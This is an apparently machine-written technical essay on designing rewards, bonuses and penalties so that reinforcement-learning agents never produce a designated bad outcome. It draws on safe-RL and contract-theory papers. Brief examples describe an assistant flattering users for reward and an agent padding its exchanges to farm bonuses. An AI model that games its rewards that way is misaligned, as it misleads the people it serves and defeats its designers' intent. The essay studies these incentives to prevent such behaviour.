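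The proposition is correct, but the conclusion is too pessimistic. Disjoint supports are sufficient to exclude the outcome, but they aren't necessary. If the principal can pay large enough bonuses, the agent needs only one action that never produces the outcome, even if that action shares other outcomes with the actions that can produce it.

### The proof of Proposition 1

The two actions, a and a′, have no outcome in common, so if a′ can produce Y', a cannot. In that case, the principal adds a bonus s to every outcome that a can produce and leaves the other rewards unchanged.

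1. Whatever outcome a leads to, the agent receives the bonus. The immediate value of a is E[max(−b, R(Y) + s)], which grows without limit as s grows.
2. No outcome of a′ carries the bonus, so the value of a′ stays where it was.
3. If s is large enough, the agent prefers a to a′.

In the AI assistant example, action a is to ask for more detail and a′ is to give the extreme answer. With a budget of 10 and one round left, asking is worth 1 and the extreme answer is worth 9, so a bonus above 8 on the outcome "neutral" makes the assistant ask.

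The published proof compares only a and a′, but the agent may have other actions. Suppose a third action can produce both Y' and some of the outcomes that carry the bonus. Its value then also grows without limit as the bonus increases. But if it produces Y' with probability p, it earns the bonus with probability at most 1 − p. Once s is large enough that clipping no longer affects any outcome of a, each further unit of bonus adds 1 to the value of a and at most 1 − p to the value of the third action, so a eventually has the higher value.

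This extra step completes the proof and shows that disjoint supports aren't necessary. The only fact the proof uses about a is that a cannot produce Y'. If two actions have disjoint supports, at least one of them cannot produce Y'. But an agent can have such an action even when no two of its actions have disjoint supports.

### One avoiding action is enough

The stronger result is not in the paper. It rests on three assumptions: the list of actions is finite, the principal can make bonuses as large as it likes, and there is a limit to how much the agent can gain or lose in later rounds. The last assumption always holds in the survival bandit if the bonus applies at only one step, because the horizon and the original rewards are finite.

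Let a₀ be an avoiding action with expected reward r(a₀), and let the principal add s to every outcome except Y'.

1. If s is large enough, no outcome except Y' can exhaust the budget. Clipping then has no effect on a₀, which is worth r(a₀) + s.
2. Take any action a that produces Y' with probability p. Let k(a) be its expected reward before the bonus, with the loss from Y' limited to b and all other rewards counted in full. With the bonus, it is worth k(a) + (1 − p)s.
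3. In the last round, the agent prefers a₀ when s > [k(a) − r(a₀)] / p.

As with penalties under full liability, any s that exceeds the largest of these ratios and is large enough for the first step excludes Y'. If rounds remain, the principal has to add v̄ − v̲, the spread in the value of continuing, to the numerator, because the agent's later prospects could favour the dangerous action by up to that amount.

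The condition is also necessary, since no change to the rewards can help if every action gives Y' a positive probability.

If the loss from Y' exceeds the budget, the formula equals the penalty threshold from the case of full liability, [r(a) − r(a₀)] / p, plus the part of the loss that the agent doesn't bear. The penalty threshold was 70 for the extreme answer compared with asking. An assistant with a budget of 10 doesn't bear 90 of the 100 points lost when a person is very dissatisfied, so if asking is its only alternative, it needs a bonus of more than 70 + 90 = 160.

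Like a penalty, a bonus can fail to exclude Y' when the agent can adjust its probability continuously.

### The assistant without the option of asking

Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply their conclusion to the assistant in Example 4. When the assistant can ask, they recommend a bonus on "neutral". They write that if it could not ask, the principal could not ensure that "very dissatisfied" never occurred when the budget was low. However, a large enough bonus should ensure this, because the moderate answer is an avoiding action, even though the two remaining actions overlap.

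Suppose that the budget is 10, one round is left, and the principal adds s to every outcome except "very dissatisfied". If s is at least 10, even a dissatisfied person costs the assistant no more than its budget. The two answers are then worth

moderate: 0.1 × (−20 + s) + 0.9 × (10 + s) = 7 + s

extreme: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × (10 + s) = 9 + 0.95s.

The moderate answer is better when 0.05s > 2, that is, when s > 40. Y' then has probability zero under every optimal policy, contrary to Example 4.

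| Bonus s | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate answer | 8 | 17 | 27 | 47 | 67 |
| Extreme answer | 9 | 18.5 | 28 | 47 | 66 |

A small bonus slightly strengthens the assistant's preference for the extreme answer, which leads by 1 without a bonus and by 1.5 with a bonus of 10. The assistant's losses were already capped at 10, so raising the reward for "dissatisfied" from −20 to −10 makes no difference to it. But the bonus on "satisfied" favours the extreme answer, which produces that outcome more often. A principal who saw this result would be wrong to give up on bonuses.

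At other budgets below 50, the same calculation gives s > 50 − b. The assistant must stand to lose more than 50 in total, counting both what it already owns and the bonus it would miss. A bonus slightly above 50 therefore works at every budget in the last round.

In fact, the principal could pay the same amount c after every outcome, including Y'. With full liability this has no effect on the agent's choice. With limited liability it does, because

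max(−b, R(Y) + c) = c + max(−(b + c), R(Y)).

The payment effectively raises the budget from b to b + c, so the agent has more to lose. The agent forfeits the payment, like a deposit, if things go badly enough.

Part of Example 4 survives. Let x, y and z be the rewards that the assistant actually experiences for a very dissatisfied, a dissatisfied and a satisfied person. The moderate answer is better when 0.1y + 0.9z > 0.05x + 0.95z, or

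y > (x + z)/2.

To exclude Y', "dissatisfied" has to be worth more than the midpoint between the two possible results of the extreme answer. With full liability this condition holds, because the midpoint is −45 and "dissatisfied" is worth −20. With a budget of 10 it fails, because the midpoint is 0 and "dissatisfied" is worth −10. Penalties cannot raise y, and they cannot push x or z below −10, so the midpoint never falls below y and no combination of penalties will exclude Y' at this budget. The principal has to use a bonus, and a bonus of just over 20 on "dissatisfied" alone is enough, since it raises y above 0.

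### What overlap costs

Overlap makes it harder to reward one action without also rewarding another. The total variation distance measures how far apart two outcome distributions are. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(Y) − q(Y)|.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with disjoint supports. For the moderate and extreme answers, the differences are 0.05, 0.1, 0 and 0.05. The distance is half their sum of 0.2, or 0.1. Asking is at distance 1 from both answers.

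Suppose a reward modification changes the agent's experienced reward by different amounts for different outcomes, and let D be the gap between the largest and smallest change. The modification can then change the difference in expected reward between two actions by at most D × TV, where TV is the total variation distance between their outcome distributions. This is because turning one distribution into the other requires moving a total probability of TV between outcomes, and moving one unit of probability changes the modification's expected effect by at most D.

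With a budget of 10, the extreme answer leads the moderate one by 1. Because the distance between them is 0.1, any modification that reverses this must have a D of more than 10. A bonus on "dissatisfied" alone needs no more than this minimum. The bonus has to be slightly above 20, but clipping removes the first 10 points, so the effective change is slightly more than 10. Asking trails the extreme answer by 8 points, but the distance between them is 1, so a D of just over 8 is enough to reverse the order. A point of bonus therefore has up to ten times as much effect on the extreme answer's comparison with asking as on its comparison with the moderate answer.

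The distance between an action that avoids Y' and one that produces it with probability p > 0 is at least p, because their probabilities of producing Y' differ by p. Overlap between their other outcomes can therefore make the change in reward needed to exclude Y' large, but it cannot make exclusion impossible.

How large the change in rewards must be depends on what the principal wants to preserve. One drastic option is to replace all the rewards, assigning 0 to Y' and 1 to every other outcome. Every action that avoids Y' is then worth 1, and every other action is worth 1 − p, where p is its probability of producing Y'. This excludes Y' with small rewards, however much the actions overlap. But the assistant then has no reason to prefer a satisfied person to a dissatisfied one, and asking for detail is worth as much as giving a helpful answer.

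Rare disasters cause the most trouble for a principal who wants to keep the original rewards. Suppose the extreme answer leaves someone very dissatisfied only one time in two thousand and satisfies everyone else. With a budget of 10 and one round left, that answer is worth 9.99. A bonus on every outcome except Y' would then have to exceed 2.99 / 0.0005 = 5,980. A bonus on "dissatisfied" alone can be much smaller, because the total variation distance between the extreme and moderate answers is still 0.1. But it has to raise the experienced reward for "dissatisfied" above 9.9, almost the 10 that a satisfied person is worth. The principal can either give an enormous bonus for almost every conversation or teach the assistant that it hardly matters whether people are satisfied.

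### Side effects of large bonuses

Three bonuses exclude Y' in the original example, with a budget of 10, one round left and all three actions available. They have quite different consequences for the principal.

| Bonus on | Must exceed | Assistant's choice | Value to the principal | Expected bonus at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Neutral" only | 8 | Ask for detail | 1 | 8 |
| Everything except Y' | 40 | Moderate answer | 7 | 40 |
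| "Dissatisfied" only | 20 | Moderate answer | 7 | 2 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend the bonus on "neutral". It excludes Y', but the resulting assistant asks for detail when it could have given a moderate answer worth seven times as much to the principal.

The bonus on everything except Y' leads the assistant to choose the best of the actions that avoid Y'. Once the bonus is large enough to end the clipping, each of these actions is worth its original expected reward plus s, so they are ranked as the principal intended. The size of the bonus is a drawback only if rewards are money rather than numbers in a training program. In that case, the principal pays a bonus of 40 for an answer worth 7.

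The bonus on "dissatisfied" adds the least reward on average, because the assistant earns it only one time in ten, but it rewards a bad outcome. A bonus of just over 20 does little harm, since a dissatisfied person is then worth slightly more than 0 and a satisfied one is worth 10. But if the principal adds 32 to be safe, a dissatisfied person is worth 12. If the assistant could also give a deliberately useless answer that always left people dissatisfied, it would choose that answer over the moderate one, which would be worth only 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2. The bonus would then prevent the worst outcome but make the second worst certain.

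A bonus on every harmless outcome also rewards the agent just for continuing. The agent cannot exploit this in the survival bandit, where the number of rounds is fixed in advance, but it may be able to in other settings. For example, an assistant that earns 40 extra points per exchange has a reason to stretch one answer over five exchanges, much as the agents on the lava grid went round in loops.

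The effect of a bonus also depends on what the budget represents. If it is money, a bonus increases it, and the agent can lose the extra money later. If it is a person's patience, changing the assistant's reward does not make the person more patient. A dissatisfied person with 10 points of goodwill will still leave, even if the assistant's modified reward for that outcome is positive. The principal then has to track the bonus separately from the budget. With one round left, this makes exclusion easier, because the experienced reward becomes max(−b, R) + s. The two answers are then worth 8 + s and 9 + 0.95s, so any bonus above 20 is enough.

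Jarne Ornia and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025, main track) acknowledge that mechanisms like these can have unforeseen side effects and leave the practical design to future work.

### The condition in contract theory

For decades, economists working on contract theory have studied a closely related problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, cannot see what an agent does and can only pay for results. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version. Each action has a cost to the agent, such as effort, and leads to each outcome with some probability. The principal sets a non-negative payment for each outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost.

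Costs give the agent reasons to prefer one action over another that do not depend on outcomes. If all of an agent's reward comes from outcomes, two actions with nearly the same distribution over outcomes must also have nearly the same value, so the lead that the principal has to overcome shrinks as the overlap grows. With costs, a careless action can have almost the same outcome distribution as a careful one and still cost the agent much less.

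In 1991, Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz published a condition for when payments can induce a given action, which Dütting and colleagues restate. The principal can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions (a random choice among them with fixed probabilities) produces the same outcome distribution at a strictly lower cost. The condition is necessary because such a mixture would earn the agent the same expected payment as the action under any set of payments, but at a lower cost. At least one action in the mixture would then be better for the agent than the one the principal wants.

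An avoiding action always passes this test against actions that risk Y'. Any mixture that includes a risky action, however rarely, gives Y' a positive probability, so it cannot have the same distribution as an action that never produces Y'. Only a mixture of other avoiding actions could make an avoiding action fail, and no such mixture costs less than the cheapest avoiding action. The principal can therefore always induce some avoiding action, though it may be unable to choose which one.

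An example from Dütting and colleagues shows both what overlap prevents and what it only makes costly. The outcomes are a loss of 200 for the principal, no change, and two kinds of success worth 21 each. The action names below are added for readability.

| Action | Loss of 200 | No change | Success A | Success B | Cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8 |
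| Hasty B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Careful A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Careful, either | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 |

Suppose the designated outcome is the loss of 200, and the principal pays t for success A and nothing for any other outcome. The hasty action is then worth 0.9t − 8 to the agent, and the careful one is worth t − 10. If t is below about 8.9, the agent stays idle and the loss never occurs. If t is between 8.9 and 20, the agent is hasty and the loss occurs one time in ten. If t is above 20, the agent is careful and the loss never occurs. A moderate bonus is therefore worse than none at preventing the loss, a more extreme version of what happened to the assistant with s = 10.

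The best contract of this kind in the paper pays exactly 20, which leaves the principal with a profit of 1. But at 20, the agent does equally well with the careful and hasty actions. The cheapest contract that induces a costly action typically produces such a tie, and economists usually assume that the agent breaks it in the principal's favour. A guarantee of exclusion can't depend on that assumption, so the principal has to pay a little more than 20.

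The last action in the table fails the test of Hermalin and Katz, because choosing between careful A and careful B at random gives the same distribution at a cost of 10 instead of 11, so no ordinary contract can induce it. Dütting and colleagues show that an ambiguous contract can, if the agent judges each action by the worst payment rule that might apply. The principal announces that it will pay 22 for either success A or success B, but doesn't say which one. The agent then breaks even on the last action under either rule, but could make a loss on any other action except idling. The principal's expected profit rises from 1 to 10.

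This would be a dangerous way to exclude an outcome. A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises expected reward. If it thinks the two rules are equally likely, each success is worth 11 on average. The careful actions are then worth 1 and the hasty ones 0.9 × 11 − 8 = 1.9, so it chooses a hasty action and risks losing 200. An agent that assumes the worst can also act hastily by tossing a coin between hasty A and hasty B, which guarantees it an expected 1.9 under either rule. The paper shows more generally that the advantages of ambiguity disappear when agents can randomise.

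### How overlap raises the price

The cost of overlap is easiest to see in a proof from Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*. In their model the principal sees only a signal about the agent's action, and they ask what the agent could be induced to do if someone else designed the signal. Their construction needs only two signals, high and low. The desired action always produces the high signal, and cheaper actions produce it with probability p. The principal pays only for the high signal, and the payment has to be at least

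(extra cost of the desired action) / (1 − p).

This has the same form as the threshold for a bonus on every outcome except Y'. The low signal corresponds to Y', and 1 − p is the probability that the signal reveals the wrong action.

Suppose careful work costs the agent 4 and careless work costs it 1. If careless work produces the high signal 25% of the time, a payment of 4 is enough. The required payment rises to 8 if that probability is 62.5%, to 30 at 90% and to 300 at 99%. Some payment works for any probability below 100%.

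The principal may not want to make this payment. If careful work brings in 10 and careless work brings in 3, the principal can pay 1 for careless work and keep 2. Paying 8 for careful work also leaves 2. Above 62.5%, careful work requires a payment of more than 8, so a principal who only cares about profit will settle for careless work. Babichenko and colleagues find a roughly similar result in general. The designer of the signal can choose p so that the agent's expected payment is anything from its own cost up to the point where the principal would rather settle for the cheapest work. Unlike most principals, one who wants an outcome never to occur is willing to keep paying beyond that point.

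### Punishing what only a forbidden action can produce

In the 1970s, James Mirrlees and Bengt Holmström drew attention to a case in which the principal can enforce good behaviour at almost no cost. If some outcome can occur only when the agent has done something forbidden, the principal can attach a severe penalty to that outcome. An agent that behaves well never incurs the penalty, so the penalty imposes no risk on it and can be as large as necessary. Economists call this a shifting support because the set of possible outcomes changes with the action.

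If the agent has an avoiding action, Y' is always an outcome of this kind. When Y' occurs, the principal knows that the agent did not take the avoiding action, even if that action and the one it took share all their other outcomes. This is why overlap did not matter under full liability.

When every outcome is possible under every action, however, no outcome proves which action the agent took. Mirrlees analysed an example in which output follows a bell curve whose centre depends on effort, so very low output is strong evidence of low effort. By punishing very low output severely enough, the principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal result, but it can't reach it, and it will occasionally punish an agent that worked hard.

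Limited liability rules out the severe penalty. A bonus for every outcome except the chosen one restores the same incentive, but the principal must pay it every time the agent behaves well, even though a well-behaved agent would never have paid the penalty.

*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) distinguishes three cases that help show where this substitution stops working: the principal can pay or charge any amount, it can pay any amount but cannot charge, or it cannot charge and can pay only up to a maximum. The principal can induce the same actions in the second case as in the first, because it can add the same amount to every payment until none is negative. This raises the total it pays but leaves the agent's ranking of the actions unchanged. A maximum payment is a more serious restriction, because the required bonus may exceed it.

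An agent's preferences can also limit the effect of a bonus. Xia points out that a risk-averse agent's utility may reach a limit as its income grows. Forethought's proposed utility function, which never exceeds 1, is an example. If an action produces Y' with probability 0.05, the risk of missing the bonus reduces such an agent's expected utility by at most 0.05. If the action also saves the agent effort worth 0.06 in utility, no bonus will stop the agent from choosing it, even though another action would avoid Y'.

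## How large a penalty must be when consequences come later

Limited liability caps any penalty at the budget plus the value of continuing, so a principal has more control over an agent that bears its penalties in full. For a single choice, the penalty only has to exceed the dangerous action's advantage divided by the probability that the action produces Y'. But most agents make many choices, and a wrong one may not lead to Y' until much later. In the meantime the agent keeps collecting reward, and discounting makes the future penalty count for less. Both effects raise the penalty required, sometimes enormously.

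### A fixed delay

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a threshold for the penalty in problems where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but it will, whatever the driver does. They call such a state irrecoverable. The designer has to say which states count as violations, such as the collision, but doesn't have to know which states are irrecoverable. The proof only requires a limit on how long an irrecoverable state can last before the violation, which for the car is the time it takes to brake to a halt.

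In the modified problem, an agent that reaches a violation stays there forever and receives −C at every step. Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and suppose a wrong action leads to a violation within H steps.

1. At best, the agent collects r_max for H steps after the wrong action and −C from then on. The discounted total is [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).
2. At worst, an agent that stays safe collects r_min forever, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ).
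3. The safe total is larger when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With any such C, every wrong action is worse than every safe one, so an optimal agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a violation. (H counts from the wrong action here, as it does in the proof by Thomas and colleagues. The assumption they state starts counting one step later, so anyone who takes H from there should add 1.)

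When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1/γ^H − 1.

| Discount factor | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 151 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 37,600 | 7.6 × 10²² |

These are penalties per step. Receiving −C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), which is 100C at γ = 0.99 and 10C at γ = 0.9.

The required penalty grows with delay because the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away must be about 37,600 times as large as an immediate one to matter as much. An agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The required penalty is modest if the violation comes within that range and very large if it comes much later. If the agent counts rewards only up to a fixed horizon and the violation comes after it, no penalty has any effect.

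The formula covers the worst case, in which behavior that leads to the outcome earns the highest possible reward and behavior that avoids it earns the lowest. Many problems need a much smaller penalty. Suppose the AI assistant can either give moderate answers forever, for an average reward of 7 per exchange, or flatter the person for a reward of 10 per exchange. After ten exchanges of flattery, the person is very dissatisfied and leaves for good.

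| Discount factor | Moderate answers | Flattery, before any penalty | One-time penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 65.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 44.6 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 20.0 | 6,124 |

A patient assistant needs no penalty, because producing the outcome would lose it too many future exchanges (the threshold at γ = 0.9 is negative). An impatient assistant gives almost no weight to what happens after the tenth exchange, so the penalty must be hundreds of times as large as any other quantity in the problem.

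The principal can avoid such large penalties by penalizing the agent sooner. If the program can recognise when the car can no longer stop, it can treat that state as the violation. H then falls to 1, and at γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.11 instead of 37,600. This requires knowledge of the environment that the designer may not have.

The agent may not know its environment exactly either. Thomas and colleagues extend their guarantee to an agent whose model predicts a set of possible next states, as long as the set always includes the true one and the agent plans for the worst state in it. The agent then acts safely in any state where it still estimates the value of at least one action to be r_min/(1 − γ) or more. If the model is very uncertain, there may be no such action, and the guarantee then does not apply.

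Their experiments used four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. The program recalculated C from the smallest and largest rewards recorded so far. A violation meant falling over or, for the half-cheetah robot, touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, the robots' returns were similar to or better than those of robots trained with several existing safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, a larger value led to fewer violations and slower learning. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, reused the formula and added a learned estimate of danger that reduces the agent's positive rewards when the agent is at risk. They report considerably fewer violations than six other methods across seven simulated robot tasks. Both sets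 of results come from agents that were still learning, so they show that the formula is a useful guide but don't test the guarantee, which is about optimal policies.

### Why a larger penalty does no harm to an optimal agent

A principal rarely knows H or the exact rewards, and so will probably set the penalty above the threshold. Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that the excess does not matter for an optimal agent. They study deterministic control systems in which the agent receives a single penalty when it fails. Their central idea is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. From any state outside it, the agent will eventually fail, and they assume that this happens within some maximum time.

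Under this assumption, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy stays in the viability kernel. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a failure ten steps after the wrong action, Massiani and colleagues' formula gives about 11.6. Thomas and colleagues' formula gives 10.6 as a single penalty. The difference of 1 is the reward that the agent in the first model can still collect in the step where it fails.

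They also show that when the penalty is above the threshold, the optimal policies are exactly the best of the policies that never fail. Since these policies never incur the penalty, the principal loses no performance by making it far larger than necessary. But Massiani and colleagues point out that in practice a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration or numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

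Penalties are better at enforcing a probability of zero than a small positive limit. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a single choice. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns 1 and always leads to failure one step later, and the discount factor γ is 0.1. The principal will accept a discounted probability of failure of up to 0.01, so the agent should take the risky action one time in ten. But a penalty P makes that action worth 1 − 0.1P. The agent always takes it if P is below 10 and never takes it if P is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, and any mixture of the two actions is optimal. So no penalty can ensure that the agent takes the risky action exactly one time in ten, but any penalty above 10 prevents failure entirely.

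### When chance decides whether the outcome occurs

In most problems a wrong action makes Y' possible but not certain, and Y' may occur only after several unlucky events. The argument for the single-choice case still works if we replace the probability of Y' with its discounted probability. For a given policy, this is the sum over all steps of the chance that Y' first occurs at that step times the discount factor for that step.

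Let G be the largest amount by which any policy's return can exceed that of the best policy that avoids Y'. G is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). Suppose every policy that can produce Y' does so with a discounted probability of at least η.

1. A one-time penalty P on Y' lowers the return of each of those policies by at least Pη. It leaves the best avoiding policy unchanged.
2. If P is greater than G/η, every policy that risks Y' is worse than the best avoiding policy. Exclusion follows.

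Such an η always exists in a problem with finitely many states and actions if we consider only policies that take the same action every time they are in a given state. There are finitely many of these policies. For example, there are 59,049 with ten states and three actions. Each one either cannot produce Y' or produces it with positive discounted probability, and the smallest of these finitely many positive probabilities is also positive.

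The proof needs one more step for policies that choose actions at random, because a policy that takes the dangerous action one time in a trillion has a tiny discounted probability of Y'. If such a policy were optimal, every action it sometimes takes in the states it visits would be optimal too. The agent could then fix one of those actions in each state so that Y' stays reachable. This would give an optimal non-random policy that risks Y', which we have just shown is impossible.

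A principal can find a usable η without examining every policy. Suppose there are n states and every possible transition has a probability of at least m. If a non-random policy can reach Y' at all, it can do so along a path that never visits a state twice, and so takes at most n − 1 steps. The discounted probability is therefore at least (γm)^(n−1), so the principal can calculate a sufficient multiple of G from n, m and γ. With ten states, m = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 1.1 billion times G is enough, though this is probably far more than the problem needs.

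The formula for a fixed delay fits the same pattern, with η equal to γ^H. If a wrong action leads to a violation within H steps only with probability q, while safe actions carry no risk, then η is at least qγ^H and the per-step threshold becomes

C > (r_max − r_min)/(qγ^H) − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a probability of one in a hundred raises the threshold from 0.11 to about 110. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a more ambitious extension in which even the safe actions may carry a risk of up to p. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their condition can hold only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also state that q cannot exceed p, and in that case no penalty satisfies the condition.

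No single penalty works for every problem. For any penalty P, however large, there is a problem in which a risky action gains g and produces Y' with a probability below g/P, so the agent will take the risk. Each finite problem has a sufficient penalty, but a principal who must choose the penalty before knowing the problem has no guarantee that it will be large enough. This applies to anyone who trains an agent with one penalty and then deploys it in many different environments.

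The argument can also fail when the number of states is infinite, because the smallest discounted probability may then be zero. Massiani and colleagues face the same difficulty with their assumption that the time to failure has a maximum. For example, a motor balancing a pole may be too weak to save it once it leans past a certain angle. In a smooth mathematical model, a pole only just past that angle can take arbitrarily long to fall, so an agent with a discount factor below 1 has little reason to avoid going slightly too far. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models often predict unlimited times to failure that people do not observe, so the assumption may be reasonable for the real system.

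### The minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works for any task rewards within known limits. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it makes the unsafe outcome as unlikely as any policy can. Where the lowest achievable probability is zero, a safe policy never produces that outcome. Their tasks have no discounting, but each ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state.

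They build the penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest that the task can take on average, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of a safe ending, measured at the state where the difference is largest. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be below the minmax penalty, which is the smaller of r_min and

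(r_min − r_max) × D / controllability.

The required penalty is again the largest possible gain divided by the smallest relevant probability. The agent can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D by being less safe, and doing so raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least a certain amount.

Taken literally, the definition of controllability gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two routes that both avoid lava, and the formula is then undefined. The proof only requires pairs of policies whose safety differs somewhere. If the definition is restricted to those pairs, controllability is 1 in any environment without chance, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues intend.

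Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy is safe if the reward in unsafe states is below the minmax penalty. It also states that the optimal policy is unsafe if that reward is above the minmax penalty. This second claim is too strong, as the paper's own small example shows.

The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, with a middle state on the way to the goal. Every step has a reward of −1. One action moves the agent to the middle state and the other to the unsafe state, but each has the opposite effect with probability p. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise stays there. If p is zero, the total reward is −2 for the route to the goal and −1 for the route to the unsafe state, so the agent ends the task in the unsafe state. It heads for the goal once the reward for the unsafe state is below −2,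 the same threshold the formula gives.

When p is above zero, the formula gives a larger penalty than necessary. The middle column below comes from comparing the expected totals of the two actions.

| p | Lowest possible chance of an unsafe ending | Reward must be below | Minmax penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.33 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.67 | −10 |

At p = 0.25, a reward of −3 is above the minmax penalty, yet the optimal policy is as safe as possible. As p approaches one half, the reward needed to make the optimal policy this safe approaches −3, while the minmax penalty grows without limit. The principal can still rely on the formula to give a sufficient penalty, but not the smallest one.

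Calculating the diameter and the controllability exactly would require knowing every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The program records the smallest and largest rewards so far, and the smallest and largest values the agent has predicted for the states it has visited. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the smallest predicted value minus the largest, or with the smallest reward if that is lower. This treats the controllability as 1. If the environment involves chance, the researchers expect the penalty to keep growing because each accident lowers the agent's predictions. That is plausible, but Theorem 1 covers only the exact penalty.

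They tested the method on a grid with lava, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the agent's chosen one. Over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, fixed penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers raised the probability of a random action to 0.5, the estimated penalty grew, but failures still became more common because the agent started next to the lava and could not always avoid it.

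A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazard, with up to 1,000 steps per episode. Touching a hazard ended the episode, with a reward of −1 for robots trained by other methods. Over ten runs, the estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate compared with a standard learning algorithm and two that limit a separate safety cost, even though the researchers had set that limit to zero. It also lowered the return. When hazards no longer ended the episode, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the robot still touched them less often than robots trained by the other methods, but it had trouble earning reward while avoiding them.

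### A theorem that seems to remove the threshold

Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) claim in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that if a safe policy exists, any reward for a violation that is lower than the task reward makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. If so, a penalty would only have to be slightly worse than an ordinary step, and most of these calculations would be unnecessary.

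Their proof gives every safe run the task reward at every step and every unsafe run the violation reward at every step. It therefore assumes that the task reward never varies and that the agent collects none of it before the violation. With a constant task reward, a tiny penalty does rule out a violation that the agent can avoid, because the agent gains nothing by taking the risk. Likewise, when r_max equals r_min, the formula for a fixed delay requires only that −C be below the ordinary reward, however long the delay.

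The claim fails when rewards vary. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the safe action earns 0 forever, while the wrong action earns 1 per step for ten steps and then the violation reward of −0.1 forever. The violation reward is lower than any task reward, but the wrong action is worth about 6.2 and the safe one 0. The principal has to lower the violation reward below about −1.9 to make the safe action optimal, as the earlier table shows.

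The paper's more useful contribution is a way to penalize an outcome that depends on history. Omi and colleagues use what they call a safeguard, a small program that tracks what the agent has done. In their Minecraft-like grid, for example, touching lava is a violation until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, so whether the agent has broken the rule depends on more than its current square. Adding the safeguard's memory to the state turns the rule into a condition on the new state, and the principal can then use the thresholds above unchanged.

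### The cheapest modification is hard to find

So far the principal could choose any sufficient penalty. It may instead want to change the rewards as little as possible, for example because it pays them in money. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues showed in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) that this is much harder.

The designer knows the environment and can change the reward for each action in each state, which gives finer control than a principal has when rewarding only outcomes. Certain actions are forbidden in certain states. The agent may choose any non-random policy whose score is within a small margin ε of the best, and the designer wants all of those policies to avoid forbidden actions in every state they visit. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward.

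They prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless a large class of difficult problems can also be solved efficiently. Even approximating the smallest change to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs is NP-hard. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, that square root is 100.

The problem is hard because there may be exponentially many policies that avoid the forbidden actions, and the designer has to work out which of them can be made the best with the smallest change to the reward. Finding the smallest change that makes one particular policy the best is much easier.

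The problem is easy in the special case where the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10, the only permitted action earns 4, and the permitted action must earn 1 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change lowers the forbidden action's reward to 6.5 and raises the permitted action's reward to 7.5. By this measure of size, combining a penalty with a bonus requires a smaller change than using either alone.

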